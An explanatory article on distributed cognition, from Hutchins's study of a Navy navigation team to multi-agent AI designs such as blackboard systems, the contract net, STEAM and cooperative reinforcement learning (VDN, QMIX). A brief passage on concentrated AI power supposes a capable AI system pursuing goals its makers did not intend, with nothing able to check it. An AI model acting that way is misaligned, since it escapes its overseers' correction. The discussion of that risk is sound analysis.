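# Distributed cognition and cooperative decision-making as designs for AI systems

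## What is distributed cognition, and what would an AI system built on it be?

Distributed cognition is a theory in cognitive science which holds that remembering, reasoning and deciding are often the work of a whole system of people, tools and records, so a researcher who looks only inside one head will miss much of how the work gets done. The field took its present name in the mid-1980s, and its best-known advocate is Edwin Hutchins, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of California, San Diego. AI researchers arrived at similar arrangements separately, first with cooperating programs, then with learning agents that train to act together, and since 2023 with groups of language models that divide up a job and pool their answers. The practical question about such designs is how well they work. The political question is whether a few companies or governments might find it harder to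 keep a capability to themselves if it depends on many cooperating systems. Hutchins's original case involved no AI, but it is still the clearest place to start.

### One position fix on a Navy ship

Hutchins came to the subject more or less by accident. In November 1980 he was on a US Navy ship studying its steam plant operators, and after most of a week below the waterline he went up to the bridge, partly for the fresh air. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) writes that the navigation team there caught his attention, and in 1984 he began a proper study. He expected to learn how individual navigators think, but after his first period at sea he decided that what mattered was how the team shared the thinking.

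Hutchins (1993) notes in *Learning to navigate* that one person usually navigates a ship alone, but that a team takes over close to port, where the calculations can exceed what any individual can manage. On the *Palau* (a pseudonym), the team had up to ten members and usually fixed the ship's position every three minutes. *Review Symposium* (Keller and Bazerman, 1996) describes how the team makes a single fix. Two bearing-takers, one on each side of the ship, sight three landmarks through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale in view. They report the bearings to a recorder on the bridge, who writes them in a log and repeats them aloud. A plotter then draws the bearings on the chart with a hoey, a tool much like a protractor.

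| Stage | What the person does | What the instrument or record does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sighting | Picks out the landmark and lines up the sight | Alidade and gyrocompass turn a direction into a number | Three digits on a scale |
| Reporting | Reads the number out at the right moment | Intercom carries it to the bridge | Spoken digits |
| Recording | Writes the number down and repeats it | Log keeps it after the scale has moved on | Written digits |
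| Plotting | Sets the hoey and draws a line | Chart holds the landmarks in their true relation | Three lines that cross |

A little geometry shows how much of the computing the people never do. Let *x* be distance east and *y* distance north. If landmark *i* stands at (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) and its bearing from the ship is *θᵢ*, measured clockwise from north, then the ship's unknown position (*x*, *y*) satisfies

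(*xᵢ* − *x*) cos *θᵢ* = (*yᵢ* − *y*) sin *θᵢ*.

Two landmarks give two equations, enough to find two unknowns, but nobody on the bridge solves them. Cartographers recorded the landmarks' coordinates long ago when they printed the chart, the compass and alidade supply the angles, and the solution is where the pencil lines cross. Hutchins, quoted in Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, calls each step "a trivial task for the person who performs it". The position results from the order of the steps. The summary *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* adds that the chart is a permanent record, whereas each new reading on a gauge replaces the last.

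Hutchins, in *Cognition, Distributed*, argues that such tools replace one mental task with a different one rather than amplifying a navigator's abilities. Suppose a ship covers 1,500 yards in three minutes. Most people would work out its speed with pencil and algebra, but an experienced navigator sees at once that it is 15 knots, because the speed in knots equals the hundreds of yards covered in three minutes. This works because three minutes is a twentieth of an hour and a nautical mile is roughly 2,000 yards, so the conversion factors cancel. The shortcut applies only to three-minute intervals, so for 4,000 yards in seven minutes the navigator uses a nomogram, a card with logarithmic scales for distance, time and speed. The navigator lays a straightedge across the two known values and reads the speed, about 17 knots, off the third scale. The division is built into the card's scales, so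 the navigator only has to line up an edge and read a number, which people are good at.

The procedure on the bridge also catches mistakes. Two lines are enough to locate the ship, so the third is a check. If one bearing is wrong, the small triangle where the lines cross grows larger, and the plotter can see it. Seifert and Hutchins, in *Learning from Error*, watched and recorded teams on several ships and found surprisingly many errors, nearly all of which the teams caught and corrected themselves. This was partly because sailors start by taking bearings and move up towards plotting, so whoever receives a bad number has usually done the job that produced it. Some ships also assign an evaluator, a qualified navigator who only watches how the others work. This leaves one fewer skilled person to do the work, so the team may make more errors, but it also catches more of them.

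Dividing the work also let some errors through. To a bearing-taker, a bearing may be just three digits to read off a scale, while the plotter has to think of it as a direction. Seifert and Hutchins observed that bearing-takers therefore often failed to notice implausible readings that they could easily have recognized, and passed them along. They suggested showing the full circle of directions on the compass display, so that the person reading the number would have some idea of where it pointed.

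When a major mechanical failure forced the *Palau*'s team to work in a new way, parts of the new division of labour emerged without a plan, as individuals adjusted to their immediate circumstances. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, goes so far as to argue that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did. A sceptic could answer that the members discovered it in pieces. Either way, no one sailor could have described the whole solution at that moment.

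### The two principles

*Distributed Cognition* (Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh, 2000) builds the theory on two principles. One concerns the unit of analysis, which is what a researcher sets out to explain. The process being studied sets the unit's boundary, which need not be one person's skull. If a pilot, a dial and a co-pilot together remember an aircraft's correct speed, all three form the unit. As a rule of thumb, the boundary belongs where little information crosses it, so it can shift from moment to moment. While a bearing-taker lines up a landmark, the unit is one person and a sight, but seconds later it includes the recorder at the other end of the phone line.

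The other principle concerns what counts as a cognitive event. Most cognitive scientists describe thinking as the transformation of representations (things that stand for other things, as a number stands for a direction), and they look for those transformations inside the head. Hutchins and his colleagues also include transformations outside it. When people read a direction from a dial, say it aloud, write it down and draw it as a pencil line on a chart, the whole sequence counts as cognition in their account. The process also extends through time, since the chart records the work of surveyors who may be long dead.

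Hollan and colleagues argue that social organization is itself a kind of cognitive architecture, because who reports to whom largely determines how information flows through a group. Rearranging the same people can therefore change what the group is able to work out, which matters for anyone designing a team of programs. Hutchins's computer simulations of communicating groups also suggested that more communication is not always better, so adding connections is not a safe default.

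### Does the ship think?

Philosophers have mostly debated a related idea, the extended mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998 that a process outside the head is part of a person's cognition if we would readily call it cognitive were it to happen inside the head. A notebook that someone always carries and trusts could then be part of that person's memory.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that Clark wrongly infers that a tool is part of thinking from the fact that it is coupled to a thinker. They illustrate the mistake with a joke in which a pencil thought that two and two make four "because it was coupled to the mathematician". Nerve cells, similarly, are coupled to the muscles they drive but are not part of them. Adams and Aizawa argue that showing that a notebook remembers requires a "mark of the cognitive", an account of what makes a process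 cognitive. They propose that cognition involves representations whose meaning does not depend on convention. A thought about a tree would qualify, but the digits in a ship's log would not, because their meaning depends on agreement among sailors.

Robert Rupert, another critic Blomberg discusses, accepts that thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but sees no need to call them part of the mind. He thinks a researcher can study the sailor together with the chart and still locate all the cognition in the sailor. He adds that the representations passed around a group seem merely conventional, and that they prompt real thoughts in individual heads.

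Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, answers that much of the dispute is a misunderstanding, and that the critics' own account of cognition rules out extended minds only by adding implausible claims. The more general defence appeals to function. On this view, a pencil can do part of a job that is cognitive as a whole, even though the pencil doesn't think on its own, just as a single neuron doesn't.

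That defence works better for the notebook than for the ship. Blomberg notes that the *Palau*'s phone line is a narrow channel with a simple message format, which is where a boundary drawn by information traffic should fall. By that test, the bridge looks like several thinkers linked by narrow channels. He concludes that the theory seems to need a further claim to treat the whole crew as one cognitive system, namely that a group can be an agent in its own right, and he leaves open whether that is true. The objection that coupling alone proves nothing seems correct. The remaining dispute is partly about how widely to use the word "cognition".

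An engineer can leave that dispute open, because even the critics accept that such groups compute. By Blomberg's account, Adams and Aizawa call Hutchins's subject "naturally occurring computation", and Rupert agrees that the groups compute after a fashion. Blomberg sees no problem with tracing representations through a workplace to understand its work and technology. Hollan and colleagues give an example from airline cockpits. Pilots rarely think of airspeed as a number, and instead look at where the needle sits on a round dial relative to where it should be. Designers who replaced the dial with a digital strip removed the features that pilots had been using. That mistake can be identified without deciding whether the dial was part of the pilot's mind. The Boeing 737-700 went back to the old dial, drawn on a screen.

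Hutchins (2013), in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, says that distributed cognition is a way of looking at things and makes no empirical claims, so no experiment could refute it. For the same reason, an engineer cannot use it to predict that ten programs will do better than one. It suggests what to look at (who sees what, in which form, and where an error would show), but engineers need experiments to find out whether a design works better.

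### From crews to AI systems

A language model is a neural network that is trained on text and produces text, including code and instructions to other programs. An agent is a program that observes, decides and acts in repeated steps; today it is usually a language model with tools and a memory. A team is several agents that work on one task and can exchange information, and a swarm is a very large team.

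Suppose a shop wants to know why its website keeps losing orders. An agent called the orchestrator splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. It might have one agent read the server's records and another inspect the payment code. They post their findings in a shared workspace, which is a folder, forum, log or other record that all the agents can read and write to. A third agent proposes a repair. Then a verifier, a test or program that scores proposed solutions without human judgment, places a thousand practice orders and counts how many go through.

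Much of this has a counterpart on the *Palau*. The log and the chart are shared workspaces. The triangle on the chart does part of a verifier's job, although a person still has to judge it. The navigator is a looser match for an orchestrator, supervising the work while most tasks are set by standing procedure. The plotter has taken bearings and so knows how they go wrong. Agents running on the same language model also have a common background, but they haven't learned one another's jobs and may well have the same blind spots.

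An AI system built on distributed cognition would be a team whose ability depends on how its agents are organized. The agents would hold different pieces of information and pass on results in a form the next agent can use, and some step would make errors visible. Ten agents that each attempt the whole job separately, with someone picking the best answer, may be very useful, but they are not a team in this sense.

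The word "distributed" causes trouble here, because people use it for three things that need not go together.

- **Computation.** Many machines share the arithmetic of one model. A provider, the company that trains or runs a model, may spread a single large model over many chips because it does not fit on one. It is still one model, and one company can alter it or switch it off.
- **Knowledge and decisions.** Many agents see different things and make their own choices. In a warehouse, each robot might see only its own aisle and pick its own route, while a single firm owns all of them.
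- **Ownership and control.** Many parties each decide what their own systems do. Fifty hospitals might each run the same open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, on their own computers. The fifty copies may never exchange a message, yet no single party can withdraw them all.

Knowledge on the *Palau* was distributed, and no one on the bridge was aware of everything going on. But the Navy owned the ship, and a single conning officer was responsible for its movements. Showing that a team thinks well together therefore doesn't show that it spreads power, and a designer who promises both needs to support each claim separately.

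Fears about power in AI also mix two conditions. One is concentration of capabilities, where a few AI systems can do what no others can, alone or combined. Everyone else depends on those few, and if one of them fails, or pursues something its makers did not intend, nothing of comparable ability exists to check its work or oppose it. The other is concentration of control, where a few people or organisations decide what capable AI systems do, however many systems there are. A small group with enough obedient AI systems might need little cooperation from the workers, officials and soldiers whose refusal can otherwise restrain it.

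Control can be concentrated without capabilities being concentrated, and vice versa. A company that directs a million ordinary agents has concentrated control. A single system that is more capable than any other and answers to many governments would concentrate capabilities while spreading control, at least formally. Control of even one agent may also be divided among the orchestrator that assigns its work, the person it works for and the provider that runs its model.

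## How did early AI systems divide a problem among cooperating programs?

On the *Palau*, the log and the chart held the team's results, and standing procedure determined when each sailor acted. Programs that solve a problem together need substitutes for these records and this procedure. Between the 1970s and the late 1990s, AI researchers tried building cooperation around a shared record, a program that hands out the work, the organisation of a network, or an explicit joint plan.

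### A shared record: Hearsay-II

Speech recognition suited a division among cooperating programs because no one kind of knowledge is enough to determine what a speaker said. For example, "till" and "tell" may sound alike, and the grammar may allow either. *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) describes a Carnegie Mellon University system that split the job among thirteen specialist programs. One cut the sound into segments, another guessed at syllables, and others proposed words, checked the grammar or predicted which word might come next.

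The specialists communicated only by reading from and writing to a shared workspace called the blackboard, which held hypotheses such as "the word *by*, from 0.52 to 0.72 seconds, credibility 80 out of 100". Each specialist had a condition describing the kind of hypothesis it could work on. When a change on the blackboard met that condition, the specialist's job joined a queue, and a scheduler ran whichever waiting job it rated most useful.

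Erman and colleagues follow one question through the system, a query to a collection of computer science abstracts: "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?"

1. The lower-level specialists turned 2.25 seconds of sound into segments, then syllables, then 90 candidate words. Only four of the six spoken words were among them. "Any" and "Feigenbaum" were missing.
2. Another specialist joined neighbouring candidates into short sequences and kept four. Two were right ("are" at the start and "and Feldman" at the end), and two were wrong ("eight" and "Shaw and Marvin").
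3. The grammar allowed 292 words after "are", and a check against the sound eliminated 277 of them. The best survivor was "Reddy", with a rating of 85. The correct word, "any", had 65.
4. The scheduler therefore tried the other end of the sentence. Of the 100 words that could come before "and Feldman", 24 survived the check, and "Feigenbaum" came top.
5. Working leftwards, the specialists added "by" and then "any". The program that attached "any" found "are any" already on the blackboard and merged the two pieces into a complete sentence.

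The wrong guess at step 3 did little harm, because the system could approach the same sentence from somewhere else.

By the end of 1976, Hearsay-II had a vocabulary of 1,011 words. In a test on 23 new utterances, it produced the wrong database query for 9 percent (two utterances) and got at least one word wrong in 19 percent. The test was small, and its only speaker had already recorded 20 to 30 sentences for tuning. Still, the first complete version, in January of that year, had failed on more than 90 percent of sentences with a vocabulary of only 250 words. The researchers substantially reworked the set of specialists over the next eight months, which was possible because each specialist depended only on the blackboard.

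This design centers on a shared record, the blackboard. The expertise is spread over many specialist programs, but a single scheduler with access to the whole blackboard chooses which one works on it next. In one experiment, the word-for-word error rate was 29 percent with the scheduler's ranking and 48 percent when every triggered specialist ran. The unranked version also took more than twice as much processing.

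The accuracy of the credibility ratings limited how well the scheduler worked. At the word level, a correct hypothesis ranked on average between fourth and fifth against about 20 wrong ones. When the researchers let promising hypotheses steer the early stages, results got worse, so they ran those stages in a fixed order instead.

A rival system at the same university, HARPY, did better without a blackboard. Its designers compiled the sounds, words and grammar into one network of 15,000 nodes, and the program searched for the path that best matched the recording. On the same task, HARPY had a semantic error rate of 5 percent, compared with 9 percent for Hearsay-II, and used about a third of the computing. Erman and colleagues attribute this mainly to a wider search, better rules for how adjoining words blend, and more tuning. They also concede that once a satisfactory method for a problem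 exists, programmers can compile it into a single procedure that may be faster and at least as accurate. They expected HARPY's approach to have difficulty with tasks that need more varied kinds of knowledge. Their reading seems fair, though it makes the blackboard look like a design for problems that people don't yet understand well.

### Announce, bid, award: the contract net

A blackboard requires memory that every program can access. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of nodes (processors with their own programs) that share no memory and communicate only by sending messages. The protocol allocates work by inviting bids, much as a business puts a job out to tender.

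A node with a task to give away becomes the manager for that task and broadcasts an announcement. The announcement briefly describes the task and gives the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid should include and a deadline. Idle nodes rank the announcements and bid on one that suits them. The manager compares the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, which becomes the contractor and later reports back. A contractor may also split its task and announce the parts, so the same node can be a contractor for one task and a manager for another.

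Suppose a manager needs photographs of two fields and three drones could take them. Each drone would need the following number of minutes:

| Drone | North field | East field |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 15 |

The manager announces the north field, receives bids of 4, 5 and 9 minutes, and awards the job to A. It then announces the east field. Only idle nodes bid in Smith's version, so A cannot bid, B wins with 12 minutes, and both photographs are ready after 12 minutes. If B had taken the north field and A the east, both would have been ready after 5 minutes. Even waiting for A to finish the north field and then do the east would have taken only 9 minutes in total. The manager gave each job to the best bidder at the time, but no node compared the two jobs together.

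A bid can contain more than a single number. Smith's demonstration was a simulated network for tracking vehicles. Managers selected nodes to get different types of sensors spread over an area, while the sensor nodes gave priority to nearby managers. Each bid therefore listed a node's position and sensors. Smith's *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) has the nodes solve a different kind of problem, the N Queens puzzle of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

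Each manager controls only the task it announced, so no single node's failure stops all negotiation. If a contractor breaks down, its manager can announce the job again. But a lack of bids could mean that every node is busy, that the suitable ones prefer other work, or that no node can do the task. Waiting helps only in the first two cases, so Smith added special replies that let a manager find out which case applied. A node could also win several contracts at once, because its bids were binding and it could have more than one outstanding. Smith let the extra jobs queue, accepting a less even workload in return for fewer messages.

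The protocol also assumes that bidders are honest. If the nodes belong to different owners, a node might bid for every job and carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995 Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser extended the protocol so that a contractor agrees in advance how much it will pay if it backs out.

### Tentative results: functionally accurate cooperation

Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) distinguish task sharing, in which agents divide up the work, from result sharing, in which they pass each other information such as partial results. The contract net is a method of task sharing, and Smith thought it best suited to problems that break into fairly independent pieces. Lesser and Daniel Corkill, at the University of Massachusetts, worked on problems that can't be divided this way. Their approach, functionally accurate cooperation, lets nodes exchange results that may be incomplete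 or wrong, as long as the network ends up with an acceptable answer.

Lesser (1991), in *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving*, gives an example with two listening stations, A and B, whose areas overlap. An aircraft flies through A's area and into B's. Station A detects it at times 1 to 3, misses it at times 4 and 5, and picks up an echo at times 4 to 7. Working alone, A would join the real readings to the echo and report one long false track. Station B detects the aircraft at times 5 to 10, but that track is too short for much confidence.

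B sends A its tentative track. A's first three readings fit that track if A's sensor briefly missed the aircraft, so A revises its answer and fills the gap. B's short track becomes part of a longer one. A's remaining readings fit an echo of the same aircraft, and B's data help confirm this. Neither station needed all of the other's raw recordings. Choosing the better of the two original answers would not have been enough, because A had to separate readings it had grouped together.

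Lesser and a colleague first tried dividing a problem among cooperating programs with three complete copies of Hearsay-II. Each copy received an overlapping stretch of a spoken sentence and sent the others only its guesses at phrases. Together, the three reached the same result as the single system, slightly faster. Lesser and Corkill, in *The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (1983), report that performance declined only gradually as up to half the messages were lost.

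The same trials exposed a problem that the researchers called distraction. A node with noisy data would quickly produce a wrong phrase and send it out, and nodes with better data then spent time trying to build on it. Some nodes also kept producing inferior alternatives after finding a good solution, since nothing redirected them to other work.

The vehicle-monitoring testbed was a simulator for studying these problems and took between fifteen and twenty person-years to build. Each simulated node was a full system, modeled on Hearsay-II, that tracked vehicles by their sounds. Researchers used a hidden answer key to measure whether a message had helped or misled the node that received it. They could also vary the sensor errors, the skill of the specialist programs, the communication links and which nodes had authority over others.

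The first large set of experiments compared a network of four equal nodes, which broadcast to each other, with a five-node hierarchy, in which the fifth node combined the others' results. Lesser and Corkill also varied whether nodes sent results unprompted or only on request, and whether they set their own priorities or followed directions. They considered the runs with noisy, distracting data the most interesting, but their article gives no figures for the comparison. They did only a few runs with networks of 10 to 20 nodes because each run needed three to five hours of computing. The experiments are therefore better evidence that network organisation is worth studying than for any particular way of organising a network.

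Organisation is still the central element. The designer decides which area each node covers, where it sends its results and how much weight it gives each sender's results. If these choices are wrong, the nodes duplicate work or send each other misleading results. Lesser argues that splitting up a search tends to make it larger, because each node chooses its next step with less information. In one of his examples, a node picks a job rated 50 over a job rated 40 because it hasn't yet received another node's result, which would have changed those ratings to 40 and 60. A single program would have had that result first and chosen correctly.

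### An explicit commitment: joint intentions, SharedPlans and STEAM

Programs that exchange results also need a rule for what to do for their partners when the shared job can't be completed. In *Teamwork*, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque (1991) approached this by asking what distinguishes a convoy from cars that happen to be on the same road. Suppose Alice is leading Bob, who doesn't know the way, and she hears on the radio that the only bridge is closed. If each had only a private goal of reaching the destination, Alice could reasonably drop hers and turn off, leaving Bob driving towards the bridge.

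The proposed solution is a joint commitment built on mutual belief. In a mutual belief, each member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. A team is jointly committed to a goal *p* when three conditions hold.

- The members mutually believe that *p* is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that they all want it to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer worth pursuing, each member keeps a "weak" goal. This means either pursuing *p* in the ordinary way or, after privately concluding that *p* is finished or hopeless, trying to make that conclusion mutually believed.

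The duty to tell the others follows from the last condition. Once Alice believes the trip is impossible, she can no longer pursue it in the ordinary way. But her private belief doesn't end the joint commitment, because only a mutual belief can do that. She can therefore keep her weak goal only by trying to make it mutually believed that the trip is impossible, which normally means telling Bob.

A real network cannot satisfy the definition literally. If messages sometimes get lost, Alice cannot be sure that Bob received hers, Bob cannot be sure that his acknowledgement arrived, and no number of further acknowledgements removes the uncertainty. Working systems use a weaker standard, usually treating a delivered message as good enough.

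Joint intentions specify when a team may stop, but give little guidance on how it should divide the work. Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus (1996) give more in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, with a theory called SharedPlans. A group with a complete SharedPlan agrees on a recipe, which is a set of steps for the whole action. For each step, some member or subgroup intends to carry it out and can do so, and the others intend that it should succeed. If two cooks are making dinner and one needs the only large pan for the main course, this intention gives the other a reason to leave it free. Grosz and Kraus also define partial SharedPlans, because people usually begin working together before they have settled every detail. The theory describes what collaborators must believe and intend, but a programmer still has to find a practical way for them to form those beliefs and intentions.

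Milind Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, turned both theories into a working program called STEAM. Tambe had been building simulated helicopter pilots for military training, and their earlier coordination rules had failed. In one run, a scout flew ahead while the rest of the company waited. The scout crashed into a hillside, and the others kept waiting for its report. In another run, one pilot detected that the mission was over and flew home without the others.

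Under STEAM, every pilot has the same hierarchy of team plans, and the pilots form a joint commitment each time they begin a plan. This commitment gives any pilot that finds the mission complete or impossible a general reason to tell the others, so the programmer doesn't have to foresee each case. STEAM also keeps track of which roles a plan depends on. If the company loses its only scout, the remaining members can look for a replacement among themselves or give up the plan together.

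Announcing everything would swamp the radio, so STEAM weighs the cost of a message. Leaving aside a smaller term for the nuisance of hearing old news, a member speaks when

*τ* × *C*ₘ > *C*ₛ,

where *τ* is the probability that the others do not already know, *C*ₘ is the cost of the team falling out of step and *C*ₛ is the cost of sending. Say that falling out of step would cost 20 units and a message costs 1. With a 10 percent chance that the others don't know, the expected loss from silence is 2, so the pilot reports. If a transmission might reveal the company's position and so costs 5, the pilot keeps quiet.

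This design relies on a central plan, which someone has to write and every member needs a copy of. An event that no plan covers may go unreported, and a bad estimate of *τ* can cause the silence the rule is meant to prevent. Researchers later studied such choices with Dec-POMDPs, a standard model of agents that share one reward but see different things. In these models, sending a message can be another action with a penalty and a benefit.

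Tambe was also able to reuse STEAM's general rules in simulations of a helicopter transport mission and robot soccer. The team plans were different, but the reasons for keeping teammates informed were much the same.

### What language-model systems have revived

Much of the work in building the early systems went into defining how programs would communicate. Smith's protocol specified the kinds of message, but a programmer still had to define the vocabulary for every new type of task. Agents built on language models can write to a shared workspace in ordinary English, which makes the older designs much easier to try.

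*Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Bochen Han and Songmao Zhang, 2025) describes a system that follows Hearsay-II fairly closely. Agents with different roles, such as planner and critic, post to a common blackboard. A control unit, itself a language model, reads the blackboard and selects which agents act next, and the rounds continue until the agents reach a consensus. Hearsay-II's scheduler had the same job, but it calculated priorities from credibility ratings and other numbers.

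The system in *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, by Alireza Salemi and colleagues (2025), is closer to a cross between a blackboard and a contract net. It answers questions using a large, disorganised collection of data files. Each helper agent is responsible for part of the collection. A main agent posts a request on the blackboard without addressing it to anyone, and the helpers decide for themselves whether they can contribute, so the main agent doesn't need to know in advance what every helper has. In Salemi and colleagues' tests, this arrangement performed better than one in which a central agent assigned the work.

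The system has no competing bids or awards, so it relies on each helper to judge whether its files are relevant. A helper that wrongly decides they aren't may stay silent, and the main agent could then conclude that the data is missing. The same problem arose in Smith's system when a manager's announcement drew no bids. Managers could ask every node for an explicit reply, but this required extra messages, as it would in a language-model system.

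## How can separate agents learn to act as a team?

In the early systems, programmers wrote the rules of cooperation. Smith's protocol fixed the order of announcement, bid and award, and Tambe's pilots all had the same team plans. In reinforcement learning, agents instead try things, receive a numerical reward and gradually do more of whatever earned it. If a whole team receives one reward, its members might develop a way of working together that nobody designed. In practice they often settle on a poor one, partly for mathematical reasons.

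### One reward, separate views

Researchers usually describe this situation as a Dec-POMDP, short for decentralized partially observable Markov decision process. Imagine two robots that have to push a heavy crate across a dark storeroom to a loading door. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the two-agent case with these elements:

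| Element | Meaning | The two robots |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The possible states of the world, including a starting state | Where the crate and both robots are |
| *A*₁, *A*₂ | The actions open to each agent | Push, wait or walk to another side |
| *P* | The probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The crate usually moves if both push and never moves if only one does |
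| *R* | One reward, which depends on both actions | 100 for reaching the door, −1 for every step |
| Ω₁, Ω₂ | What each agent can observe | The view from each robot's own camera |
| *O* | The probability of each pair of observations | A camera misses the crate's edge one time in ten |
| *T* | The horizon, or number of steps | 50 |

A policy tells an agent what to do after every possible sequence of its own observations. A joint policy contains one such policy for each agent, and the best joint policy has the highest expected total reward over the *T* steps. The agents may prepare their policies together, but once they start, each acts only on its own observations. Sending a message counts as an action, and receiving one counts as an observation.

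The number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of steps. Suppose each robot has two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps it can face seven observation histories (one empty, two of length one and four of length two), which gives 2⁷ = 128 policies for each robot and 16,384 pairs. Over five steps there are 31 histories and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

A lone agent also has a great many possible policies, but it can simplify planning by summarizing its history as a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state of the world. It can then work out the best action for each belief. Two agents with different histories have no common belief state. Each agent's best action depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other has seen, so a planner has to work out their choices together.

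Bernstein and colleagues measured how much harder this makes the problem in the worst case. For one agent that sees everything, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For one agent with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The exact methods take exponential time. With two or more agents, the problem is NEXP-complete, at least when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This makes it as hard as any problem in NEXP, a class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. No polynomial-time method can therefore solve every case. If theorists are right that NEXP is larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, the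 worst cases take more than exponential time.

A puzzle about tiling a floor helps show why. In an earlier paper of the same title, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) start with a square floor, several types of tile and rules about which types may lie next to each other. The environment picks two squares at random and shows each agent only one. Each agent then names a tile. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one valid floor, for instance if the squares are neighbours and the tiles don't match. To be sure of never losing a point, both agents must have memorized the same complete, valid floor plan. On a floor with about a million squares to a side, 80 coin flips are enough to pick the two squares, but the plan has to cover more than a trillion squares.

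If the agents could tell each other which squares they had received, they would only need to name two tiles that fit together. In general, free and complete communication gives the team one common history. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes such communication as collapsing the decentralized problem back to the centralized one. Missing information is only part of the difficulty, because the 2002 paper proved the same NEXP result for two agents whose combined observations would reveal the exact state of the world.

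In practice, sending a message has drawbacks, which is why Tambe's pilots weighed each one before sending it. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) found that adding communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged for every class of problems they considered. They also found useful classes that are solvable in polynomial time. The general result therefore doesn't rule out good solutions for a particular team, but it does explain why researchers mostly turned to approximate methods, including learning.

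### The climbing game

Agents that learn separately can go wrong even in a one-step game with nothing hidden. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduces the climbing game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and both receive the same payoff.

| | Agent 1: first action | Agent 1: second action | Agent 1: third action |
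|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 2: first action** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 2: second action** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 2: third action** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Suppose the agents don't know the table, so each starts by choosing at random and tracks the average reward from each of its own actions. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) calculate these averages in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Agent 1's first action averages (11 − 30 + 0)/3, or about −6.3, its second −7.7 and its third 3.7. Agent 2's averages are −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7. Both agents therefore drift towards the third action and receive 5, although they could receive 11 if both chose the first. As they choose the first action less often, they have fewer chances to discover that higher reward.

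In 50 runs by Lyu and colleagues, separate learners ended with a payoff of 5. Claus and Boutilier's learners also reached 5 first, but they kept exploring and later moved on. While agent 1 kept to its third action, agent 2 discovered that its own second action paid 6. Agent 1 then found that switching to its second action raised the payoff to 7, and they stayed there. If either agent alone then switches to its first action, the payoff drops from 7 to −30. If agent 2 mixes its first and second actions, agent 1's first action is its best choice only when agent 2 chooses its own first action more than about 77 percent of the time.

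*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this kind of failure relative overgeneralisation, where an agent chooses a mediocre action over a better one because the mediocre one earns a higher average reward across a partner's arbitrary choices. Researchers still use the game as a test, and *QSIM* (2026) includes a version with the rows and columns rearranged.

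Claus and Boutilier also tried agents that could see each other's actions and learned a separate value for every combination. This did not help much, because the agents weighted the combinations by how often the partner had chosen each action and so ended up with much the same preferences as agents that could not see their partner's actions. More optimistic rules, which gave an action extra credit for what it could earn if the partner matched it, did better in preliminary trials on a related game. A single controller that chooses both actions avoids the problem because it can try all nine combinations and keep the best. The controller in Lyu and colleagues' experiments always reached 11.

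### Training together, acting apart

Central control becomes impractical for larger teams. Ten agents with five actions each have almost ten million combined actions at every step, and the agents may not be able to report to a controller in time. Most researchers therefore use a compromise called centralized training with decentralized execution. They train the agents in a simulator or laboratory, where one program has access to every agent's observations and often the true state of the world. After training, each agent acts on its own observations.

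The training program has to turn one team reward into guidance for each agent. Value decomposition networks (VDN), introduced by Peter Sunehag and colleagues in 2017, do this by learning a value *Q*ᵢ for each action of agent *i*, such that the agents' values add up to the reward the team can expect:

*Q*ₜₑₐₘ = *Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + … + *Q*ₙ.

A sum is largest when each of its parts is largest, so each agent can pick the action that maximizes its own value, and together they will pick the combination with the largest sum.

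In many kinds of teamwork, the team's payoff can't be written as a sum of one value per agent. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a game in which agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. In the first, the team receives 7 whatever the agents do next. In the second, it receives 8 if both agents choose action B, 1 if only one does and 0 if neither does. VDN's closest fit to the second table estimated the payoff of 8 as about 6.5, so the team chose the first table and received 7.

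Their own method, QMIX, replaces the sum with a more flexible function that must satisfy one condition:

∂*Q*ₜₑₐₘ / ∂*Q*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent *i*.

In words, raising one agent's value never lowers the team's. This monotonicity condition is enough to let each agent pick its own best action without consulting the others. QMIX combines the agents' values with a small neural network and enforces the condition by keeping that network's weights non-negative. A second network sets the weights from the full state of the game, which is visible only during training. In the two-table game, QMIX learned to go for the 8. In 2018 Rashid and colleagues also tested it on small battles in the computer game StarCraft II, with one agent controlling each soldier. It learned faster and performed better than VDN or agents that learned independently, with a considerable advantage on a task that mixed unit types.

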